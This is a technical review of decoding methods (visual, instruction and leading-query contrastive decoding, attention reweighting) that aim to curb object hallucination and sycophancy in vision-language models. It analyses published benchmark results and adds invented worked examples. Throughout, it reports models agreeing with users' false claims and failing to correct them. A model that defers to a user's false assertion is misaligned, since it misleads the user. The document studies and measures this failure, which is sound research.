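*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which keeps the prompt and adds noise to the image. The reference image is √a × v + √(1 − a) × ε, where v is the original image, ε is random noise, and a falls towards 0 as the noise gets stronger. Without the visual detail, the model should rely on what usually appears in such scenes, so the reference branch should favour the objects that the model tends to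 invent.

Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) alters the instruction and leaves the image unchanged. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) added prefixes such as "You are a confused object detector" to the start of the instruction. They worked with models such as InstructBLIP, whose connecting layer uses the instruction to select image features for the language model. The prefixes made InstructBLIP mention more objects that were not in the image, and negative prefixes had the strongest effect.

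ICD's formula, z(w) − λz′(w), omits the factor 1 + α. For λ below 1, it ranks tokens in the same order as the general formula with α = λ / (1 − λ), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to α = 1.

The early results looked good. On the COCO part of POPE, the yes/no test of object presence, Wang and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Model | Absent objects | Ordinary decoding | VCD | ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
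| InstructBLIP | Random | 80.7% | 84.5% | 86.4% |
| | Frequent | 78.2% | 81.5% | 82.9% |
| | Often seen with those present | 75.8% | 79.6% | 80.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Random | 67.0% | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| | Frequent | 60.9% | 62.9% | 67.6% |
| | Often seen with those present | 59.4% | 62.1% | 64.4% |

### What happens to a user's claim

None of these questions contains a claim by the user. In an invented example of how contrast would affect such a claim, the user asks "Is there a dog? I think there is" about a picture without a dog, and α is 1.

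| Reference branch | Its logits (Yes, No) | Logits after contrast (Yes, No) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the real input gives (2.0, 1.5) | – | – | Yes |
| Noisy image (VCD) | 2.4, 0.6 | 1.6, 2.4 | No |
| Disturbing prefix, claim kept (ICD) | 2.3, 1.7 | 1.7, 1.3 | Yes |

On the real input, "Yes" leads by 0.5. The noisy image widens the lead to 1.8, so the subtraction reverses it. The prefix widens it only to 0.6, so "Yes" still leads by 0.4 after the subtraction. Contrastive decoding can remove a wrong answer only if the reference branch favors it more strongly than the real run does. At α = 1, the reference branch has to more than double the wrong answer's lead before the answer changes. With the prefix in the example, α would have to exceed 5 to change the answer.

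The same reasoning applies to the claim itself. Suppose "I think there is" adds c to the logit of "Yes" on the real input and c′ in the reference branch. After the contrast, its contribution is

(1 + α)c − αc′ = c − α(c′ − c).

If the claim is equally persuasive in both runs, c′ equals c and its full effect remains. At α = 1, the contrast cancels the claim only if it is twice as persuasive in the reference run as in the original run, and strengthens it if it is less persuasive in the reference run than in the original. VCD and ICD keep the user's sentence in both runs, so neither specifically targets the claim. Decoding that contrasts the user's wording with a neutral rewrite does target it, because the wording changes between runs.

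VCD could still work against false claims if a model relies more on the user's words when the image is noisier. But noise can also hide objects. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a picture. Its count fell to three, two and then zero as the noise increased, and with VCD the answer was still four. If noise hid whatever looked like a dog in the invented example, the reference logits might be 1.0 for "Yes" and 2.0 for "No". The contrast would then give 3.0 and 1.0, which strengthens the false "Yes".

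### Higher accuracy from saying "yes" more often

That third possibility turns out to be the common one for LLaVA-1.5. Yin, Si and Wang tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE with greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token. Half of the questions name absent objects, so accuracy and the share of "yes" answers together determine how often the model recognises present objects and accepts absent ones. The last two columns follow from the published figures:

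| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects recognised | Absent objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random absent objects | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA, plausible absent objects | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

On the COCO questions, VCD raised LLaVA's accuracy by 1.5 points, but it also made the model answer "yes" to almost four times as many questions about absent objects. Accuracy rose because LLaVA had been answering "no" too often, and most of the extra "yes" answers were correct. On the GQA questions, where LLaVA already said "yes" more than half the time, the shift toward "yes" lowered accuracy.

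In the reference branch, where LLaVA saw just the noisy image, it said "yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions because it missed objects that were there. Subtracting this branch's output, which is skewed towards "no", moves the final answer towards "yes".

A push of this kind doesn't need a reference branch. Yin, Si and Wang showed this with two methods that deliberately do nothing to improve grounding. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other answers "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. On the random COCO questions, they scored 87.6% and 89.6% with LLaVA-1.5-7B, against VCD's 88.6%. With the 13B model they scored 90.2% and 90.0%, both above VCD's 89.2%. An instruction to say "yes" can therefore look like better grounding on POPE, although it pushes the model in the same direction as a user who says "I think there is".

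Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, replaced contrastive decoding with a single constant, added to the lead of "Yes" over "No" on all 9,000 COCO questions in POPE. The best constant gave LLaVA-1.5-7B an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding. It also beat VCD, ICD and self-introspective decoding (SID), whose reference branch keeps only the image tokens that receive little attention. They chose the constant on the test questions, which favours it slightly, but fitting one number to 9,000 questions can't cause much overfitting.

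### Higher accuracy from less random choices

Many papers on contrastive decoding compare it with sampling, in which the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Sampling makes a model less accurate on yes/no questions. When asked whether a picture contained a mobile phone, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers "No" here, while sampling wrongly answers "Yes" about once in eleven tries. With τ = 0.1, the cutoff removes any token with a probability below 9.12%, including "Yes", so sampling gives the same answer as greedy decoding.

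To measure this effect, Yin, Si and Wang applied the cutoff without any contrast. These are the accuracies of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the COCO questions:

| Decoding | Random absent objects | Frequent | Often seen with those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6% | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| Sampling with the cutoff only | 85.4% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
| Sampling with ICD | 85.4% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
| Sampling with VCD | 87.8% | 85.8% | 81.1% |
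| Greedy, no contrast | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |

ICD scored the same as the cutoff alone, so its contrast had no measurable effect here. VCD did better than the cutoff alone on two of the three sets, so the cutoff can't explain all of VCD's gain. VCD also raised the share of "yes" answers on every set, which helps on COCO, where the model leans towards "no". On the GQA questions, the cutoff alone added 1.2 to 1.6 points across three models, less than the roughly 2.5% mentioned in the study's text.

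Whether a method appears to help can depend on the baseline. On the perception part of MME, VCD with sampling scored 1,362, which was 80 points more than plain sampling. With greedy decoding, VCD scored 1,390, which was 85 points less than greedy decoding alone.

Written descriptions show the same pattern. Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO images and counted the captions that mentioned at least one absent object. The measure, CHAIR, recognises only COCO's 80 object categories, but this applies equally to every row:

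| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the cutoff only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

VCD and SID used the same cutoff as the fourth row. On the two newer models, adding a contrast therefore removed most of the benefit of using the cutoff alone. Greedy decoding did best on all three models and needs only one run per token, while VCD and ICD need a second full run.

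A move towards greedy decoding helps when the right answer is the likelier one, but it could do harm when a user's false claim has made the wrong answer likelier. In the dog example, the wrong answer, "Yes", has a probability of 62% after the user's claim. Sampling would still produce the right answer, "No", 38% of the time, while greedy decoding never would. If a more forceful claim raised "Yes" to 92%, the cutoff would remove "No" before the contrast could have any effect.

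### Whether the contrast responds to errors

A balance shift and a cutoff could account for the scores even if the contrast also corrected some hallucinations. Bendre and colleagues therefore tested the contrast directly. They took the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered with "yes", about 260 of them wrongly and 3,453 correctly, and measured how much each method changed the lead of "Yes" over "No". A method that corrects hallucinations should reduce this lead when the object is absent and leave it unchanged when the object is present.

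| Method | Mean change, object absent | Mean change, object present | False "yes" answers pushed further towards "yes" | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% | 0.52 |
| ICD | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% | 0.64 |
| SID | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% | 0.69 |

The separation score is the probability that a method pushes a randomly chosen false "yes" further from "yes" than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and VCD scores only slightly higher. The rationale for VCD is that a noisy image makes the wrong answer stronger, as it did in the dog example. In these measurements, that happened for fewer than 4% of the false "yes" answers.

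ICD usually shifted the logits toward the correct answer, but a shift of 0.17 rarely changes the answer because the median gap between "Yes" and "No" was 3.16 logits. At τ = 0.1, the cutoff removes the less likely option when the gap exceeds 2.3, so it would leave only one option for more than half of the answers.

The model's internal activations may explain why the contrast is so unselective. Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations at each layer and found that it could detect whether the object was present from layer 8 onwards. Much of the same information remains in the reference branches, especially in ICD's, which receives the unaltered image. The subtraction largely cancels the information that both runs share.

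The test appears sensitive enough for its null result to be meaningful. An artificial correction built to be selective got a separation score of 0.88, and the test could detect selective effects at least nine times smaller than the methods' own adjustments. The layer analysis covers only one model and one benchmark, so it may not hold for stronger models.

For captions, the evidence is more mixed than the study's conclusion suggests. In all nine combinations of model and method, the contrast raised the logits of invented objects more often than it lowered them. However, this count includes only objects that appeared in the captions, and because the contrast helps choose the words, objects whose logits it raised are bound to be overrepresented. Comparing invented objects with real ones is safer. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD raised the logits of 66.5% of the invented objects and 61.1% of the real ones,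 the opposite of its purpose. SID raised the logits of real objects more often than those of invented ones on all three models, though by only three percentage points on InternVL3-8B.

### The case for a better reference branch

Supporters of contrastive decoding can argue that the method doesn't depend on noisy images. *ASCD*, by Wang, Aniri and colleagues, credits VCD and ICD with reducing hallucination but calls the mechanism opaque, and proposes steering the model's attention instead. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* acknowledges that handmade distortions may capture real hallucinations poorly, and uses the rejected replies in preference data to learn what to subtract. *MACD*, a method for video models, replaces random distortion with changes to the regions that the model's own feedback identifies as responsible for an error. On this view, the controlled studies show that particular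 reference branches are bad, and subtraction could still work with a better one.

The strongest evidence for this position comes from a benchmark that removes both confounds. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, built a multiple-choice question for each of 2,000 COCO images. In the main version, one of the five options is in the picture and four are not, including objects that often appear in similar scenes. There is no "yes" or "no" to favour, and the researchers read the logits of both runs before any cutoff. For a present object g and an absent object h, they calculate

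[z(g) − z′(g)] − [z(h) − z′(h)],

which is positive when the contrast favours the object that is really there. With several absent objects, they use the average. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, including those for AvisC, which like SID builds its reference branch by manipulating the image tokens:

| Method | Questions on which the contrast favours the real object | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
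|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD also failed here, breaking more answers than it repaired and reducing accuracy on single-answer questions for all four models tested. But ICD repaired 135 answers and broke only 8, which neither a "yes" bias nor the cutoff can explain. A larger contrast weight amplifies the reference branch's effect, so it helped the two methods for which that effect was nearly always in the right direction and hurt the other two.

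ICD's success on this test is compatible with its failure on POPE. Both studies found that it shifts LLaVA's logits slightly, mostly toward the correct answer. A small shift can decide between several options with similar logits, but it does little to overcome a three-logit lead on a yes/no question.

But the benefit doesn't carry over to every model. ICD lowered accuracy on single-answer questions from 47.2% to 41.7% on InstructBLIP-7B and from 21.8% to 12.8% on the 13B version, even though Wang and colleagues had reported gains with InstructBLIP. The larger version started barely above the 20% expected from guessing, so it may have handled the format poorly. SID and AvisC improved accuracy on all four models. On Chen and colleagues' yes/no questions, AvisC also raised the share of present objects recognised from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the share of absent objects accepted from 8.1% to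 7.0%.

Lee, Tsai and Chiu (2024) had already examined the choice of reference image in *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models*. They compared four kinds of reference branch: a noisy image, an image blurred by shrinking and enlarging the original, no image, and an edited image into which a generator had inserted the object named in the question. They counted how many answers each method changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. With InstructBLIP, every method corrected more answers than it spoiled, but all of them spoiled some, and noise and blur spoiled more than the other two. They warn that these new errors could mislead users even when the overall score rises.

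They also found that models react differently to altered images. InstructBLIP tended to answer "yes", while LLaVA-1.5 tended to answer "no". Subtracting those answers can therefore make InstructBLIP more sceptical and LLaVA-1.5 more accepting.

The edited images follow the principle of the dog example most closely. If the picture has no dog, drawing one in makes "Yes" much stronger in the reference branch, so subtracting that branch makes "Yes" less likely. If the picture already has a dog, the edit changes little. On POPE's most plausible absent objects, InstructBLIP's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 77.9% with noise and to 82.9% with edited images. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.5% with noise and to 81.1% with edited images.

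The gains over ordinary decoding may be inflated, because part of them may come from the cutoff. LLaVA-1.5's starting score of 83.2% on the random questions is close to what Yin, Si and Wang measured with sampling and well below their greedy score. The comparison between noise and editing isn't affected, since both used the same cutoff. On the random questions, though, noise raised LLaVA's score by three points, while editing didn't raise it.

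### The missing test on users' false claims

None of the controlled studies adds a user's claim to the question, and no test of VCD or ICD on such claims appears to have been published. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, where they added false hints to POPE and other benchmarks. They compared their own decoding method with step-by-step prompting, more detailed prompts and a self-feedback method called Volcano, but not with VCD or ICD. They argue that ordinary remedies for hallucination may not be enough because they don't address a model's tendency to agree with the user. The algebra of the dog example supports this argument for any contrast that keeps the claim in both runs.

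The POPE results don't settle the question, because a user's claim could change how the reference branch behaves. Without a hint, a noisy image makes LLaVA-1.5 more likely to answer "no". If the prompt includes "I think there is", the same image might leave the model with only the user's claim to rely on.

A test would have to separate false assertions from false denials. When Zhao and colleagues contradicted the correct answers to POPE's hardest questions, 98% of the answers that Qwen-VL changed went from "yes" to "no", compared with 9% for mPLUG-Owl2.1. A method that only pushes every answer towards "yes" would therefore appear to reduce deference in Qwen-VL but would make mPLUG-Owl2.1 worse. The test would also need to include true claims and use greedy decoding as the baseline.

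Edited images seem to suit users' claims better than the other reference branches tried so far, because the editor could add whatever the user asserts. A false denial would require removing an object from the image, and a wrong count or colour would require changing only that detail. Lee and colleagues found that such fine edits often failed.

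## Decoding that contrasts the user's wording with a neutral rewrite

*Towards Analyzing and Mitigating Sycophancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Leading Query Contrastive Decoding (LQCD), which compares the model's response to the user's question with its response to a neutral rewrite. Methods that use noisy images or disturbing prefixes leave the user's claim in both runs. A 2025 revision of the paper was published in the journal *Neurocomputing* in 2026. LQCD recovers much of the accuracy lost to wrong hints. However, most of that recovery seems to come from deleting the user's claim, and subtracting one run's output from the other's can make the model reject a correct claim.

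### Two wordings of one question

LQCD answers a question in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the question without the user's claim, so "Is there a dog? I think there is" becomes "Is there a dog?"
2. The vision-language model runs on the image once with each wording, giving the logits zₙ for the neutral question and zₗ for the leading one.
3. The method combines them as (1 + α) zₙ(w) − α zₗ(w).
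4. The usual plausibility cutoff removes unlikely tokens, and the model picks its next token from the rest.

In the invented dog example, the picture has no dog, and the user's wording gives logits of 2.0 for "Yes" and 1.5 for "No". Suppose the neutral question gives 1.0 and 2.0. With α = 1, the contrast produces

"Yes": 2 × 1.0 − 2.0 = 0

"No": 2 × 2.0 − 1.5 = 2.5.

The probability of "No" is 38% with the user's wording, 73% with the neutral question and 92% after the contrast.

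LQCD uses the neutral rewrite as the main run and the user's wording as the reference branch, whereas visual and instruction contrastive decoding use the user's own input as the main run. Setting α to 0 in LQCD therefore gives the model's answer to the rewritten question, and in this example that answer is already correct.

The first version of LQCD used α = 0.1 throughout. At that weight, the probability of "No" would be 76%, barely more than the rewrite achieves alone. The revision makes the weight grow with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs' probabilities, P and Q:

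JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q).

The divergence is 0 when the runs agree and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when they have no likely words in common. In the dog example it is about 0.06. If a user wrongly says that a green traffic light is red, both runs will probably begin "The color is", so the divergence stays small until the next word, where the hint matters.

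### Recovery from wrong hints

Zhao and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They used GPT-4V to add a wrong hint to each question, such as "It seems like there isn't" when the question was about a dog that was in the picture. People then checked and corrected GPT-4V's output.

On POPE's hardest questions, Qwen-VL's accuracy was 82.2% with neutral prompts. Wrong hints cut it to 49.0%, and the method raised it to 85.6%. Accuracy recovered less fully on RealworldQA, a set of 765 questions about everyday scenes, most with several possible answers. Qwen-VL's accuracy with wrong hints rose from 10.72% to 51.76%. CogVLM2 reached 47.71% with the method, compared with 63.66% without a hint, a difference of 122 questions.

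A poor rewrite could cause such a shortfall, for example by dropping a detail that the model needs. The subtraction itself can also fail when a question has more than two possible answers, because it raises every answer that the hint made less likely. In another invented example, the picture shows three footballers and the user suggests two:

| Logits | "two" | "three" | "four" |
|---|---|---|---|
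| Neutral question | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| User's wording | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| After contrast, α = 1 | −0.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The neutral question alone would give the right answer. The hint lowers "four" more than "three", so the contrast raises "four" more and makes it the top answer.

LQCD also did better than chain-of-thought prompting, a more detailed prompt, and the self-feedback method Volcano. One likely reason is that the other methods leave the user's claim in the prompt while the model generates its answer.

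LQCD slowed generation by 19.5% to 37.1%. Two separate runs would roughly double the time, so the implementation presumably shares work between the runs or does them in parallel. LQCD also needs access to the model's logits, which many commercial services don't provide in full, whereas rewriting a question works with any model.

### How much the rewrite does alone

In the revision, an ablation labelled as prompt engineering only reached an F1 score of 77.4, compared with 84.3 for the full method and 10.6 with no defence. If this version uses the rewritten question without the subtraction, as its label implies, the rewrite accounts for about nine tenths of the gain.

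A text-only version of the method gives clearer evidence. Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, used the same formula with α = 1 and a cutoff of τ = 0.2. Their models had to decide whether a review was positive or negative. In the harder version of the task, the prompt cites invented details from the review and asks whether they support the wrong verdict. Llama-2-7B had these accuracies on 2,000 Yelp reviews, with three invented details in each prompt unless noted:

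| Prompt or method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original question, no invented details | 97.25% |
| No defence | 57.10% |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 55.20% |
| Prompt to think twice | 48.30% |
| Neutral rewrite only | 75.55% |
| Neutral rewrite with contrast | 76.65% |

The rewrite recovered 18.5 points and the contrast added only 1.1, or about 22 reviews. Both prompts that asked for more thought lowered accuracy.

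The quality of the rewrite also limits the method. A rewrite equivalent to the original question should have brought accuracy close to 97%, so the rewriting model probably kept some of the invented details or lost part of the question. With three invented details, the full method was about as accurate as the undefended model was with one, at 75.15%.

The method recovered much more accuracy when the false claim was a separate sentence, such as "I'm pretty sure it's negative." On film reviews from IMDB, this kind of claim cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 93.30% to 35.95%, and the method restored it to 91.80%. When the question itself contained one invented detail, the method raised accuracy only from 44.20% to 61.75%. In that setting, it lowered the accuracy of the stronger Llama-3-70B from 87.30% to 85.60%.

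The phrasing of hints may help explain why deleting them works so well. *SWAY* (2026), a study of how wording affects sycophancy in language models, cites controlled experiments in which statements produced substantially more sycophancy than questions, and first-person phrasing increased it further. The hint "I think there is" is a first-person statement, and the neutral rewrite removes it, leaving only a question.

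Another component of the revision, a sentiment scaler, should have no effect in its published form. The first version had found that some models deferred more when a hint was more emotional. But the published formula multiplies every token's score by the same factor s before normalization, and

s p(w) / Σ s p(u) = p(w) / Σ p(u),

so the factor cancels. The software may apply the scaler differently. If it multiplied the logits, for example, it would change how random the choice of token is.

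### Gains on questions without a hint

The revision also improved answers to ordinary questions, raising accuracy on MME without a hint from 63% to 80%. But if a question is already neutral and the rewrite leaves it unchanged, both runs have the same logits z, and the contrast has no effect because (1 + α)z − αz equals z for every α.

Part of this gain may come from the cutoff, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this. Their first version drew answers at random from the model's probabilities, and Yin and colleagues had shown that the cutoff makes such sampling behave more like greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues found that the cutoff alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, from 73.9 to 80.6, compared with 83.6 for greedy decoding.

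But the cutoff is unlikely to explain all 17 points. If τ = 0.1, as in the first version, and the model can only answer "yes" or "no", the cutoff removes a wrong answer only when that answer has a probability below about 9%, so it can add at most 9 points on average. The rewrite may have made some questions clearer, or the cutoff may have removed replies that were neither "yes" nor "no".

Greedy decoding with the rewritten question, with or without a hint, would be a fairer baseline for the full method. A control from Bendre and colleagues could then test the contrast itself. They replaced the adjustment in visual contrastive decoding with random noise of similar size, and the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. If noise worked as well as the user's wording in LQCD's reference branch, the contrast's benefit would not depend on the user's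 claim.

### When the user is right

The main tests of LQCD and its text-only counterpart use hints that contradict the right answer. On yes/no questions, a program that always answered the opposite of the hint would score 100%, and the contrast pushes the model toward that opposite answer. If the hint adds c to a logit in the run with the user's wording and nothing in the neutral run, it contributes −αc after the contrast. The neutral rewrite already removes the hint's influence, so the subtraction reverses it.

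The invented cases below use the numbers from the dog example, in which a claim shifts the lead of "Yes" over "No" by 1.5. Each entry in the last three columns is the right answer's lead over the wrong one, so a negative number means a wrong answer.

| Answer to the neutral question | User's claim | User's wording | Neutral rewrite only | Contrast, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | False | −0.5 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
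| Right | True | +2.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | False | −2.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | True | +0.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 |

With the contrast, the model would answer all these questions correctly if every claim were false, beating the neutral rewrite, but it would answer all of them wrongly if every claim were true. The sycophancy and correction rates would miss some of this harm because neither counts right answers that become wrong after a true claim.

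Reversal could explain why Qwen-VL did better on POPE with a wrong hint and LQCD than with no hint, though less random sampling could also contribute. Sampling is a less likely explanation for Shangguan and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, because those results come from comparing the scores of fixed answers. Mistral-7B ranked the best answer first on 52.14% of the original questions and on 40.14% when the prompt included a wrong answer. The method raised the latter share to 57.52%, above the original level. Subtracting the run that contains the wrong answer should lower that answer's score, which helps when the answer in the prompt is always wrong.

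The size of the problem depends on α. With α = 0.1, every case in the table would have the same outcome as with the neutral rewrite, but the contrast would also have little effect. The revision's adaptive weight increases with how much a claim changes the model's probabilities, whether the claim is true or false. The revision could therefore counteract a correct hint most strongly when the hint changes those probabilities a lot.

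Zhao and colleagues included a test with correct hints in the revision. They describe the results in words and a chart but give no numbers, so readers can't calculate a correction rate or discrimination gap. With greedy decoding, using a perfect neutral rewrite without the contrast would give a gap of zero, as would any method that ignores the user.

Text-only models show a similar trade-off when researchers change the weights. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), removing a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy greatly reduced the behavior but also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

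### A right answer without a correction

Removing the user's false claim from the prompt can restore the right answer without telling the user about the mistake. If the user suggests that a picture of three footballers shows two, the neutral run receives only "How many footballers are there?" The likely reply is "Three", and the user has to notice that it contradicts their claim.

The subtraction makes an explicit correction even less likely. Beginning with "Actually" makes sense only in reply to the user's wording. If that word has a logit of 3.0 in the run with the user's wording and 0.5 in the neutral run, the contrast at α = 1 lowers it to −2.0. The method penalizes words that object to a claim along with words that repeat it, since the claim makes both more likely. A later step could compare the neutral answer with the claim and report any conflict, but LQCD does not include one.

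False premises are also harder to remove than hints. Zhao and colleagues give the example of asking "Why is the living room bigger than the double garage?" about a floor plan where the garage is bigger. Qwen-VL answered that families gather in the living room. When asked which room was bigger, it correctly named the garage, which contradicts the premise. But "What colour is the dog?" contains no separate claim to remove. A neutral version would also have to ask whether there is a dog, and a language model that rewrites the text without the image cannot identify which premises are false.

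Zhao and colleagues turned the 218 questions of the MM-Vet benchmark into "why" questions with false premises, like the one about the garage, to measure sycophancy. They do not report how well their method works on these questions.

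## Strengthening the image's influence during generation

Another group of decoding methods leaves the user's claim in the prompt and gives the image more weight while the model writes its answer. These methods can make models defer less to the user. However, most tests include either no user claim or only false ones. In the one test with true claims, models became less responsive to those as well.

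### Amplifying attention to image tokens

Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head scores the earlier tokens and converts these scores, called attention logits, into attention weights that add up to 1. The weights set how much the token draws on each earlier one.

False claims seem to draw attention away from visual input. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) compared the share of attention on video tokens under neutral prompts and prompts with a false claim. On average, the claim lowered the share by about 2 percentage points in base models and 5 in instruction-tuned models. In the instruction-tuned models, the drop reached about 15 points by layer 27. Part of the drop may occur because the claim adds text that competes for attention, and the measurements don't establish that the drop makes models defer to the claim.

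Li and colleagues tested a direct remedy on their MM-SY benchmark of user pushback. Before a head turns its logits into shares, the method replaces the logit e of every image token with

e + λ|e|,

and leaves text tokens alone. With λ = 0.9, a logit of 2 becomes 3.8, which multiplies the token's unnormalized weight by e^1.8, or about 6. If the only other token were a text token with a logit of 3, the image token's share would rise from 27% to 69%.

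| Model | Layers amplified | Neutral accuracy | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 84.7% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 4.0 |
| | 16–32 | 88.3% | 64.4% | 67.0% | 2.6 |
| | 1–16 | 26.8% | 27.8% | 1.4% | −26.4 |
| | All | 23.3% | 39.7% | 15.4% | −24.3 |
| BLIP-2 | None | 71.9% | 38.3% | 25.6% | −12.7 |
| | 16–32 | 71.5% | 34.3% | 24.5% | −9.8 |
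| | All | 61.6% | 25.8% | 28.7% | 2.9 |
| InstructBLIP | None | 78.0% | 68.8% | 71.4% | 2.6 |
| | 16–32 | 69.7% | 59.6% | 62.0% | 2.4 |
| | All | 33.5% | 32.0% | 0.1% | −31.9 |

Amplifying the upper layers of LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, cut its sycophancy rate by 30 points and its correction rate by 32. The gap between the two rates barely changed, so the model became less responsive to users without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. If users contradicted every answer, right or wrong, the amplified model would end up with about 39 right answers out of 100, compared with 20 for the unmodified model and more than 70 after fine-tuning or DPO. The effects on BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP were much smaller, and InstructBLIP's neutral accuracy fell by eight points.

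Amplifying all layers reduced LLaVA's accuracy to the level of guessing among four options, which makes its lower sycophancy rate meaningless. The change did less damage to BLIP-2, perhaps because Li and colleagues set λ to only 0.3 for it. BLIP-2's gap rose by almost 16 points, the largest improvement in the table, but its accuracy fell by ten points.

The formula itself may cause some of the damage. It raises strongly negative logits more than weakly negative ones, so it gives the largest boost to some of the patches that had received almost no attention from a head. At λ = 0.9, a logit of −4 becomes −0.4, nearly as high as a logit of 0. At InstructBLIP's setting of λ = 1.1, it becomes +0.4 and ends up higher than a logit of 0.

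### Taking attention from text

GasEraser, the method in *Don't Deceive Me* (Jiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), instead moves a limited amount of attention from text to the image. It targets attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning, and identifies them by unusually large values in certain dimensions of their internal representation. In selected heads of the first 16 layers, GasEraser removes 40% of the attention on text sinks and divides it among the image tokens in proportion to the attention each already receives. A head with 50% of its attention on a text sink and 20% on the image would end up with 30% and 40%.

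The test was GaslightingBench, a set of 1,287 multiple-choice questions. After the model answers each question, the user makes a false statement, such as claiming that a picture of one pineapple shows two. Jiao and colleagues also tried prompting the model to judge whether the user's statement is correct.

| Model | Accuracy before pushback | After pushback | After pushback, GasEraser | Asked to judge the statement | Asked to judge, GasEraser |
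|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63.3% | 24.7% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 45.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 65.9% | 19.8% | 35.6% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| InternVL2-8B | 76.9% | 33.4% | 41.5% | 70.6% | 71.3% |

GasEraser recovered 48% of the accuracy lost to pushback for LLaVA-1.5, 34% for LLaVA-1.6 and 19% for InternVL2. It added only 0.4 to 2.5 points when models were prompted for a judgement. Every statement in the benchmark is false, so a model that always objected would score perfectly in that format, and the results can't show whether GasEraser also makes models reject true corrections.

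It is also unclear why the method works. Attention sinks are not necessarily the words of the user's claim, so GasEraser may reduce the influence of text in general. Taking attention from all text tokens in the selected heads raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to 37.5%, achieving about two thirds of the full method's gain. The choice of heads mattered more, since taking attention from sinks in every head left accuracy at 24.9%. But the published rule selects heads with at most 60% of their attention on the image, which fits poorly with the stated aim of finding the heads most focused on it.

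The two methods also work best in different layers. GasEraser worked best in the first 16 layers, where Li and colleagues' amplification severely reduced LLaVA's accuracy. GasEraser moves less attention and keeps its relative distribution across image patches, which may explain why it doesn't cause the same damage in the lower layers.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) is more selective. It estimates whether the image and the text passing through each attention head raise or lower the score of a decision, and weakens the text only in heads where one raises the score and the other lowers it. A user's false claim about a clear image should produce this conflict, but so should a true claim about an image the model has misread. In the second case, weakening the text would suppress a valid correction.

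For video, *Flattery in Motion* (2025) reduces the visual input instead. The model first selects the relevant frames using a neutral prompt, so the user's opinion can't influence the choice, and then answers from those frames alone. With this method, misleading suggestions in the prompt shifted the model's attention to the frames less, and smaller models that had been more sycophantic generally benefited more.

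### Contrasting answers with and without the image

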